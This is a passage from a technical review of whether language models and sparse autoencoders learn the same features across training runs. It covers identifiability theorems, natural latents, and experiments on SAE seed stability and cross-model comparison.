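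This argument depends on the map being linear, because some map between two language models' activations exists in any case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different token sequences different activations, both before and after training. The paper reports no exceptions in billions of tests on six models and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. One could therefore convert one model's activations into another's by reconstructing the text and running the second model on it. This would work even if the second model were untrained, so the existence of such a map is not evidence that the two models have learned the same features.

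### Identical outputs and the last layer

A linear map must exist between the last layers of two models if they give exactly the same next-token probabilities and their outputs vary enough. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove this for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Such a model has a fixed vector u(y) for each token y, called its unembedding vector. If f(ℓ) is the last activation vector, the probability that y comes next is

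p(y | ℓ) = exp⟨u(y), f(ℓ)⟩ / Σ exp⟨u(y′), f(ℓ)⟩,

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The proof has four steps.

1. Compare the probabilities of two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome". Both have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is ⟨u(Paris) − u(Rome), f(ℓ)⟩.

2. Two models with identical probabilities have identical log ratios, so ⟨u₁(Paris) − u₁(Rome), f₁(ℓ)⟩ = ⟨u₂(Paris) − u₂(Rome), f₂(ℓ)⟩ for every text.

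3. Choose *d* pairs of tokens, and let the difference vectors for these pairs be the columns of a matrix G₁ for the first model and G₂ for the second. The *d* equations combine into G₁ᵀf₁(ℓ) = G₂ᵀf₂(ℓ).

4. If both matrices are invertible, f₂(ℓ) = G₂⁻ᵀG₁ᵀf₁(ℓ). The matrix M = G₂⁻ᵀG₁ᵀ does not depend on ℓ, so one linear map works for every text.

The last activation vector is therefore a list of *d* log ratios in different coordinates. Suppose a model has two neurons in its last layer, and after some text "Paris" is four times as likely as "London" and "Rome" is half as likely as "London". The base-2 log ratios are 2 and −1. Any other model with two neurons in its last layer and the same outputs must also encode the pair (2, −1) there, up to an invertible linear map.

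Step 4 requires *d* pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the *diversity condition*. Meeting this condition takes at least *d* + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has enough tokens because its vocabulary is about 50,000 and its last layer is at most a few thousand neurons wide.

The theorem also covers features that the model never outputs. If a linear probe recovers "is about dogs" from the last layer of one model, then every model with the same width and outputs has a linear probe that recovers it equally well, provided the diversity condition holds.

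*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to models of different widths and drops the diversity condition. The linear map then connects only the parts of the two activation spaces that affect the inner products with the unembedding vectors. Suppose a model has an extra neuron in its last layer, and every unembedding vector has a zero in that position. The neuron could encode whether the input is a question without affecting any probability, and another model with the same outputs could leave it out. A probe that depends on such a neuron may have no counterpart in the other model.

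Marconato and colleagues apply this to questions that one can add to a text. Let z(ℓ) be the log ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the text ℓ followed by "Is the text written in English?" Two models with the same outputs have the same z. Suppose an affine probe can recover z from one model's last activation vector for ℓ alone, before the question appears, using only the parts of the vector that affect the outputs. Then an affine probe can do so in every model with the same outputs. The property therefore holds in all of these models or in none. The theorem doesn't determine which, so it explains why linear properties recur across models but not why they arise.

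In a model that meets the diversity condition, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the log ratio of the second pair's, whatever the preceding text. The parallel directions thus reflect a regularity in the predicted text, which every model with the same predictions must share.

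The theorem covers only the last layer because that is the only layer where the log ratio depends linearly on the activation vector. At an earlier layer, a network could distort its activations non-linearly and let the following layers undo the distortion without changing the outputs. Yet most evidence for linear features comes from these earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite an investigation of six behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in which probing and steering worked best at the 15th of 28 layers. They also note that the non-linear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, and they consider it an open problem why linear structure is clearest where the theorems do not apply.

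### Nearly identical outputs

Two trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Marconato and colleagues point out that they would if both matched the true distribution of text perfectly, but a layer of fixed width may be too narrow for that. The formula also gives every token a positive probability, whereas some sequences never occur in real text. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if nearly identical outputs guarantee nearly linear agreement.

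Whether two networks with similar outputs must carry similar features depends on how we measure the difference between their outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average increase in prediction loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map comes close to aligning their last layers.

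Suppose two models are almost certain that the next word is "cat". One gives "chair" a probability of 10⁻⁹ and "spaceship" 10⁻¹², and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between the models is tiny because both words are so unlikely. But the log ratio of "chair" to "spaceship" is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other, and the proof of linear agreement requires the two ratios to be equal.

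Nielsen and colleagues build two models on this principle. In both, each text's activation vector lies closest to the unembedding vector of the correct answer, but the second model arranges the answers in a different order around the space. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes both models more confident in the same correct answers. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map aligns the two sets of activations and 0 when they have no linear relationship, never rose above 0.001.

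They also found different arrangements in trained image classifiers with two neurons in the last layer. In one training run, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example doesn't show that networks with nearly identical outputs can have different representations. Two neurons are also very few for ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

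*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of output similarity, the logit distance. This is the root mean square difference between two models' logits, which are the inner products ⟨u(y), f(ℓ)⟩ centred to average zero for each text. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = 10⁻¹⁰, this factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

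The same paper tested how this affects probes using *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On a set of labelled images, students trained to minimise the KL divergence lost much of the linear structure that let probes read human-interpretable concepts from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved more of it.

A particular probe may fail to transfer even when the mean canonical correlation is high. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the mean could be 0.99 even if 40 directions had no correlation at all, and a feature might lie along one of them. A worst-case guarantee needs a bound that holds for every text. If f₂(ℓ) differs from M f₁(ℓ) by a vector of length at most r on every text in S, the transferred probe M⁻ᵀb has error below ε + r‖M⁻ᵀb‖.

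### Earlier layers

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to earlier layers by limiting how much the rest of the network can distort distances. Suppose two networks have the same outputs and the later layers of both preserve distances exactly. The distance between two texts' activation vectors at the earlier layer then equals the distance between their outputs, so it is the same in both networks. Two sets of points with the same distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. Angles then carry over as well as probes, although the shift may change a probe's constant.

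Real networks do not preserve distances exactly. Suppose κ measures how much the later layers can stretch or shrink small distances, with κ = 0 meaning no distortion. Then the two networks' activations agree up to an error proportional to √(2κ + κ²). Because of the square root, reducing κ by a factor of 100, from 1 to 0.01, reduces the error bound only by a factor of about 12.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is difficult to test, but say that some common training techniques push networks towards it. The condition may be hard for a language model to meet. If an earlier layer separates two texts that lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities, the later layers have to shrink the distance between them.

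### Natural latents

The theorems so far start with two networks that have the same outputs. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask which properties of the data guarantee that two learners can translate each other's concepts. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. (These are variables in a probabilistic model, not units of an SAE.) They define two conditions:

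- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other.
- *Redundancy*: either observation on its own is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two separate regions of the gas. We can estimate it precisely from either region, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of molecules in one region give us almost no further information about those in the other.

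The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so that she can compute it as either r₁(X₁) or r₂(X₂). Suppose Bob's latent mediates, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix its value. Then r₁(X₁) and r₂(X₂) are also independent given that value. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

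It follows that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other. Conversely, if Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use, then it is natural. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so each observation alone must determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

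Wentworth and Lorell calculate the approximate version for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once we know it. Alice's latent is the more common side in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, so knowing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, mostly from coins with a bias near ½. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves an average of at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

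The majority is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that heads were in the majority does not explain this. In a similar example with a die, Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent, since either half of a long series of rolls gives nearly the same estimate of it. No finite batch determines the bias exactly. Rounding it more coarsely makes it easier to determine from one batch, but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

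The theorem applies to features because a redundant latent is a function of the observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two halves of a long article. You can tell from either half whether the article is in French, so any latent that fully accounts for the connection between the halves must determine the feature "is in French". The theorem doesn't guarantee this for "mentions a red triangle" if the triangle appears in only one half.

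The assumptions are strong. Both agents' probabilistic models must give the same distribution for the observations, the agents must divide the data into the same parts, and each latent must explain all the dependence between those parts. A natural latent also may not exist, and an exact one exists only if the same quantity can be determined from each part alone and explains all the dependence between them.

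For language models, the guarantee is also weaker than it appears. If a layer gives every version of the first half of the article a different activation vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies, that vector determines X₁ and so mediates trivially. The theorem then shows that "is in French" is a function of the activations, as is every other function of X₁, but not whether a linear probe can compute it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity to pass information along will tend to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest variables that mediate. This is a plausible reason for convergence, but they don't prove it.

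### From a shared space to individual features

The linear theorems show that two networks share a space of functions that probes can read, but they give no reason to prefer the features "cat" and "car" to their sum and difference. Natural latents have the same limitation, because the pair (cat, car) and the pair (sum, difference) determine each other and so are equivalent as latents. To claim that some individual features are privileged, we need a further criterion, such as independence or sparsity.

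Nelson and colleagues use *independent component analysis* (ICA), which looks for axes along which the values are statistically independent. If "cat" and "car" occur independently of each other, their sum and difference are not independent, because a sum of 2 is possible only if the difference is 0. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two runs nearly agree up to a linear map, ICA can reduce the remaining ambiguity to the order and signs of the axes. When they applied ICA to a model of microscope images of cells, it separated biological variation from differences between laboratory batches.

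A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is *structurally identifiable* if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability requires additional assumptions about the data, since independent component analysis (ICA) could return the same wrong axes every time. Features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", violate ICA's assumption of independence. ICA also returns at most *d* axes for a layer with *d* dimensions, so it cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition, which has more than *d*.

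Sparsity can determine the features even when they outnumber the neurons. Suppose some texts involve only "cat" and "car", and others only "cat" and "dog". The activation vectors for the first group lie in one plane, and those for the second lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the cat vector. With enough such groups, the data determine each feature's direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly proves that, under certain assumptions, two SAEs trained on the same activations have nearly the same decoder vectors and latent values, up to order and sign. The assumptions include small reconstruction errors, sufficiently varied sets of active latents, and decoder vectors whose sparse combinations have roughly the length they would have if the vectors were at right angles.

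*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows one list of features to be more detailed than the other. Under its conditions, each feature in the less detailed list is approximately a weighted sum of a group of features in the more detailed one, and these groups do not overlap. "Dog" could split into several narrower features, but "cat" and "car" could not be replaced by their sum and difference, because recovering either one would require both new features and the groups would overlap.

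These sparse results compare two descriptions of the same activations, but we can combine them with the linear theorems to compare two networks. If f₁(ℓ) = Az(ℓ) and f₂(ℓ) = M f₁(ℓ), then f₂(ℓ) = (MA)z(ℓ), so the second network has the same sparse feature values with different representation vectors. If each network's sparse description is unique, both networks have the same individual features, up to order and scale. For the last layers of two language models, this conclusion would require identical outputs as well as the sparsity conditions. SAEs trained on the two networks could still learn different features, because M changes the lengths of the representation vectors and therefore the penalty on each latent.

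The sparsity conditions can fail for ordinary concepts. Suppose again that "dog" never occurs without "animal", and that each feature is either 0 or 1. Separate latents for the two representation vectors rebuild every activation vector exactly, but so does the dictionary from the earlier toy experiment, where the "dog" latent has the sum of both vectors. The two dictionaries differ by more than order and sign, so at least one assumption of the uniqueness theorem must fail. The dog vector cannot be isolated from the data because it never appears without the animal vector. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap, and suggests that this is partly why specific features absorb the general ones they overlap with.

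## Experiments on features across training runs and models

The theorems about unique sparse descriptions assume conditions that nobody can fully check in a real language model, so researchers have tested directly whether features agree across training runs and models. They retrain an SAE or a language model with one thing changed and compare the results. The most controlled experiments keep the language model fixed and change only the SAE's random seed.

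### Pairing the latents of two SAEs

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 12,000 in another. Researchers usually pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, and often count a pair as a match if the similarity is at least 0.7.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents between two SAEs with the highest average similarity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) pair each latent with the most similar one in the other SAE, so several latents can share a partner. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday", and another has a single weekday latent whose decoder vector has a similarity of 0.75 to both. Both day latents then have a match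 if partners can be shared, but only one does if the pairing is one-to-one. Such cases seem rare, since Gerasimov and colleagues found a 98% overlap between the latents matched under the two rules.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this on trained SAEs by applying a random rotation to all the decoder vectors of one SAE. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7. But the threshold is loose, because it accepts vectors up to 46 degrees apart. It would match the "cat" and "happy" vectors from the earlier two-neuron example, (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

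Changing the threshold can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that in one experiment every latent has a partner with a similarity of 0.8, and that in another 77% have partners at 0.95 and the rest at 0.3. The average similarity is 0.8 in both. At a threshold of 0.7, the first experiment has more matches (100% against 77%), but at 0.9 it has none, while the second still has 77%.

### A new seed for the SAE

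Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this definition, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

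Many of the other latents were still easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs recovered the missing latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

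Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 seeds to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear in another run. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents and worked on a middle layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called 52% of the latents stable because they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% unstable because they reappeared in at most 5%. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing, almost none would be stable by this definition.

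Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstructed activations and the model's next-token predictions than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for unstable latents being active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44%). The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable latents.

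### How much depends on the SAE's settings

The SAEs in these experiments were mostly TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent values on each token and set the rest to zero. They don't need the penalty that the original ReLU SAEs use to keep most latents inactive. Another type, JumpReLU, sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2.

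| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At a similar number of active latents, the ReLU SAE is more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less accurately. The difference in accuracy does not fully explain the difference in stability, because the second ReLU SAE has more stable latents than the first TopK SAE even though both explain about the same share of the variance.

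Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They measured consistency by the average similarity of one-to-one pairs, without a threshold. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M scored about 0.80, among the highest of the seven types they tested. This score contradicts the 42% figure less than it seems to, because Song and colleagues used half as many latents, did not require the encoder vectors to match, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type.

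Their average also gives every latent the same weight, however rarely it is active. In the TopK SAE, latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group. The ReLU SAE had a larger share of rarely active latents, which lowered its average. This may partly explain the disagreement about which type is more consistent, but nobody has compared the types with the same settings under both measures.

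Even within one type of SAE, the number of active latents can greatly change the result. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable latents fell from 64% with 64 active latents per token to 3% with 256. Almost four-fifths of the latents in the SAEs with 256 were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The language model and the data were the same throughout, so this difference comes from the method alone.

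Longer training reduced the unstable share only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share levelled off at about 8%. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data the same for every seed. None of them tested the effect of this, but Lim and colleagues think a shared order probably makes matches easier to find. SAEs trained on differently ordered data might therefore agree less.

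### What disagreement between seeds means

Two SAEs can disagree even when both have found the true features. Song and colleagues created artificial activation vectors from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on them. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their matching latents, but the latents of two SAEs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match one feature well, and each run learned a different selection. With 800 features and 80 latents, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60 respectively.

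Gerasimov and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which SAEs find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. For example, one run could have latents for "cat" and "car" and another latents for their sum and difference. They tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, although the SAEs found the region those features shared.

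The unstable latents in GPT-2 partly fit this account. The directions that best summarise one run's unstable latents also summarise another run's well. But these latents are spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, measured by effective rank, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That is far more than the two dimensions of a plane, so some of the overlap would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not explain every unstable latent.

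These results are evidence against the claim that one SAE reveals a fixed and complete list of features. The features that the language model represents do not depend on the SAE, because the model's activations are the same for every SAE.

Agreement between seeds doesn't establish such a list either. In the toy experiment with "dog" and "animal", the SAE lowered its loss by assigning the sum of both vectors to one latent. This lowers the loss whatever the seed, so a latent can recur across seeds and still combine two features.

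### Comparing vectors or comparing activations

The same toy experiment shows how two latents can have identical decoder vectors but different values. Suppose 10% of texts are about animals and half of those are about dogs. One SAE has an "animal" latent that is active on all the animal texts. Another has a latent with the same decoder vector that is active on all the animal texts except those about dogs. The decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but if both latents have the value 1 whenever they are active, the correlation between their values is about 0.69. If no texts were about dogs, the correlation would be 1. Comparisons of activations therefore depend on the set of inputs, as recovery does.

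Different functions can also have decoder vectors that are similar but not identical. In the earlier construction with λ = 3, a threshold of 0.7 would match every feature with every other feature.

In trained SAEs, latents with matching decoder vectors seem to have more similar activations than in these examples. Lim and colleagues took the stable latents they had matched by decoder vector and compared their activations on held-out tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, while for the second most similar latent it was at most 0.03. Most of these latents therefore roughly matched in function as well as direction. But correlation averages over tokens, so two latents with a correlation of 0.90 may still differ greatly on rare ones.

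### A larger dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, compared eight ReLU SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The comparison tested whether a larger SAE only divides a smaller one's latents more finely or also finds something the smaller one missed.

Leask and colleagues' method, *SAE stitching*, adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. For the two smallest SAEs, latents whose closest match had a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and the others tended to increase it. They therefore used 0.7 as the boundary between new and overlapping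 latents.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-smallest SAE were new. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the SAE that had the latent. The smallest SAE therefore missed something in the layer's activations.

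For Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. Using 0.7 there as well could only have increased the number of latents they counted as new. Their approach has the advantage of basing each threshold on how the latents affect the reconstruction, but the percentages for the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

Larger SAEs also combine features that smaller ones keep separate, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder vectors. For example, the vector of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with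 a capital E.

Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

The breakdown also applies to the direction more than to the function. A text about Max Planck is about a famous German scientist too, so those properties do not determine whether a text is about Einstein. "Is about Einstein" can be a separate function of the text even if its representation vector is close to a sum of other vectors. However, the experiments do rule out, at least for these SAEs, the idea that adding latents simply completes a list of indivisible features.

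### A new seed for the language model

Retraining the language model itself changes its activations and might change any of the features it represents. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently had counterparts in the other models that were active on the same inputs. These neurons were usually easy to interpret and fell into a small number of families.

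A high correlation can arise by chance when a neuron is compared with thousands of others in a layer. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which follows such neurons through training, corrects for this by also correlating each neuron with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. If a neuron's best correlation is 0.8 with a real neuron and 0.4 with a mixture, its *excess correlation* is 0.4. The paper calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one would not be universal.

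Two networks can represent the same features and still fail this test. In the earlier example, linear probes recover "cat" and "happy" equally well from both networks. But if the two features are independent and equally common, the first network's "cat" neuron has a correlation of only 0.71 with its closest counterpart, the second network's "cat plus happy" neuron. The low share of universal neurons is therefore evidence about neurons as vehicles, but little evidence about which functions recur.

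Bricken and colleagues had already tried to avoid this problem in 2023 by comparing SAE latents instead of neurons. They trained SAEs on two small transformers with different seeds and paired the latents by their activations on the same tokens. They could not pair them by decoder vectors, because a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed meaning in the other's. Most latents had similar counterparts in the other model, and latents in the two models resembled each other more than they resembled the neurons of their own model.

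This was encouraging evidence that some functions recur, but the models had only one layer. The later work on SAE seeds also makes such comparisons harder to interpret, because a difference between two models' latents may come from the models or from the SAEs. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 42% of their latents, a similar figure for two different models would not show that the models represent different features. To show that, researchers would have to compare agreement between models with agreement between SAE seeds on a single model, using the same SAE settings and matching rule.

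### Models of different sizes and families

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether latents are arranged in similar ways in different models, even if the latents are not identical. They compared models such as Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, and Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. They paired the latents whose activations were most strongly correlated on the same text, then compared the decoder vectors in two ways.

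*Representational similarity analysis* measures the distance between every pair of latents within each model and checks whether the order of these distances is similar in both models. If the latents for "rage" and "grief" are close together in one model and far from "enzyme", the matching latents in the other model should be too. *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) first discards directions in which the vectors vary little and then looks for linear combinations of the remaining coordinates that are highly correlated between the two models.

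Scores of the second kind can be high by chance. The average squared canonical correlation for n pairs of unrelated random vectors, each with d numbers, is about d/n, so 1,000 pairs of vectors with 500 numbers each would score about 0.5. Discarding some directions reduces this effect but does not remove it. Lan and colleagues therefore paired the latents at random many times and compared the scores with those of the real pairing.

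They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, including for groups of related latents, such as those for emotions. They paired latents using only their values on text, and measured similarity using only their decoder vectors. Latents that represent roughly the same function in two models therefore also tend to have a similar position relative to other latents.

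However, the result applies only to the latents that Lan and colleagues kept. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five most activating tokens shared no keyword. Removing the first kind raised the scores considerably. This filtering is reasonable for studying how matching latents are arranged, but the result doesn't measure what share of one model's latents have a counterpart in another.

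A latent's stability is also partly predictable. Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in the same SAE were more likely to reappear with a new seed, although they had expected the opposite. They trained a classifier on Pythia 70M to predict stability from this and five other statistics. It achieved an AUROC of about 0.85 on Pythia 160M, almost as good as a classifier trained on that model. After they rescaled the statistics, it achieved 0.77 on GPT-2, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. The same kinds of latents therefore tend to be stable in different models, which could be true even if the models had different latents.

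Work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis compares whole models by the distances between their activation vectors for different inputs, without using latents. In this line of work, Gröger and colleagues found agreement between models about which inputs are nearest neighbours. Lim and colleagues see a resemblance to their own finding about neighbours, but acknowledge that it is only an analogy because their neighbours are latents rather than inputs.

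Two models can differ in the distances and nearest neighbours among their activation vectors and still let linear probes recover the same features. Suppose three texts have the activation vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one model, so the second text is the first one's nearest neighbour. If another model's first neuron is always three times as active, the vectors become (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the third text is now the nearest. The same features are linearly accessible in both models, because a probe can divide the second model's first entry by three. A low similarity score therefore does not show that two models represent different features. Researchers can test whether they do more directly by fitting a linear map between the models on some texts and checking whether a probe transferred through the map works on other texts.

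### Models that have learned nothing

Latents could also recur because of regularities in the text itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent based on texts that activated the latent. The language model then had to use the description to distinguish passages in which the researchers had marked the latent's active tokens from passages in which they had marked other tokens.

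In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

Random networks can produce interpretable latents because they preserve some of the structure of their input. If the embeddings are sparse sums of fixed vectors, multiplying them by a random matrix changes the representation vectors but not the feature values, just as a linear map between two trained networks does. A transformer also applies non-linear functions, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial tests that a random MLP could preserve this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it.

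However, the latents in random models were simpler. One was active on the token "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions", so it responded to spelling rather than to a person or place. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

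"Contains the token Stark" is a valid feature if features are defined as functions of the text, and a probe may well recover it from both trained and random models. Finding a latent for it in two trained models would be weak evidence that training leads models to the same features, because the text and its tokenization already make the feature easy to find. A latent that responds to many different words for the same idea is better evidence, particularly if SAEs trained on random models have no similar latent.

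Agreement between SAE seeds distinguishes trained from random models more clearly than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, although many latents still had high description scores. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents. If most latents in a random model respond to single tokens, each SAE can cover only some of the tokens, and different seeds may cover different ones. Training SAEs with more latents than the model has tokens would be a simple way to test this explanation.
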